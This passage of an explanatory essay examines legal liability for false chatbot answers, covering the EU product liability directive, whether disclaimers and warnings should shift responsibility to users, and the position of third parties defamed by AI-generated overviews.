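Article 15 of the directive prevents companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract. Terms that describe a chatbot as entertainment, or tell users to rely on it at their own risk, therefore cannot block a claim under the directive. A warning can still affect the outcome, because courts judge whether a product is defective by considering how safe people are entitled to expect it to be. That depends partly on how the company presents the product and what instructions it gives. Courts can also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly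 at fault. But according to the directive's introductory text, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive does not cover the harm from many false answers. People can claim compensation under it for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It would not cover a person who pays too much tax because of a wrong answer, since that loss is only financial, or the damage to the Munich publishers' reputation.

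Even when someone is physically injured, a company could dispute whether the directive applies. The directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The company could argue that a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer is information, like a misprint in a medical handbook. The injured person could reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the answer. This reply has some force because a chatbot produces its answer during use, while a handbook's text is fixed before anyone buys it. Courts have not yet decided which position is correct.

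### Should a warning shift responsibility?

The first argument for letting it do so is that usually only the user knows *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and the rule for checking answers depends partly on *L*. A developer can't tell whether someone who asks for a museum's closing time is out for a walk or planning a wedding there. A warning lets the person who knows the stakes decide whether to check, and treats that person as capable of deciding.

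Liability for every error could also make a useful tool unavailable. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this argument would expose every developer of a language model to liability for the model's mistakes, however much care the developer took. Companies might respond by having their chatbots refuse medical and legal questions. People who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer would lose some good answers along with the bad ones.

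But a user also needs to know *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong, which a general warning doesn't give. The developer can estimate it by testing the chatbot on thousands of questions, but the user sees only one answer. Experiments also show that such warnings rarely change what people do. When they fail, people who know little about the subject are likely to be harmed most, because they are the least able to notice a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the people who knew least about language models also trusted them most.

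Preventing an error can be much less work for the company than for its users. If 1,000 visitors to Aesthetify's website had each spent two minutes checking the doctors' qualifications, the checks would have taken more than 33 hours in total. The company fixed the problem with one instruction and a filter. This is a reason to hold businesses responsible for what their chatbots say about them. The reason is weaker for a general chatbot, because its developer cannot write a filter for every fact.

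Sharing responsibility between the developer and the user would avoid some of the problems of placing it all on either one. If one answer in ten million causes a loss of €100,000, compensating every victim in full would cost the developer an average of one cent per answer, while a warning that removed all liability would leave each victim to bear the whole €100,000. Full compensation might make users careless, but a court could reduce the award for someone who ignored an obvious reason to check. A specific warning, such as one that the chatbot often gets doses of a certain drug wrong, would justify a larger reduction than a notice that it can make mistakes.

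Both sides of this argument usually have a user in mind. A person whom a chatbot defames has not seen the warning, agreed to any terms or benefited from the answer. Respect for users' judgement is no reason for that person to bear the harm from someone else's decision not to check. In a defamed person's case, a warning matters only if it stops readers from believing the false statement. Riehl's own account showed that he had not believed it. Without such evidence, the presence of a warning would be a poor sign that a reader disbelieved the statement, since many people who see one still accept false answers.

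The worry about keeping the tool available applies to third parties too, because a developer can't check in advance everything its chatbot might write about people. The Munich judges considered whether a company's duty to check might begin only when someone complains. They did not have to decide, because Google had received two complaints and still had not compared the overview with its sources. A duty that began with a complaint would cost a developer far less than liability for every false statement from the start, and would still give the developer a strong reason to correct an error once it knew of one.

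A duty that begins only when someone complains protects only people who know what to complain about. The Munich publishers could point to similar overviews from three searches within about three weeks. But a chatbot's answers are private and can change from one conversation to the next, so a person may lose a job or a customer without learning that a false answer was the reason. The objection that warnings shift the burden of errors to those least able to detect them is therefore stronger for third parties than for users, who can at least read the answer and decide to doubt it.
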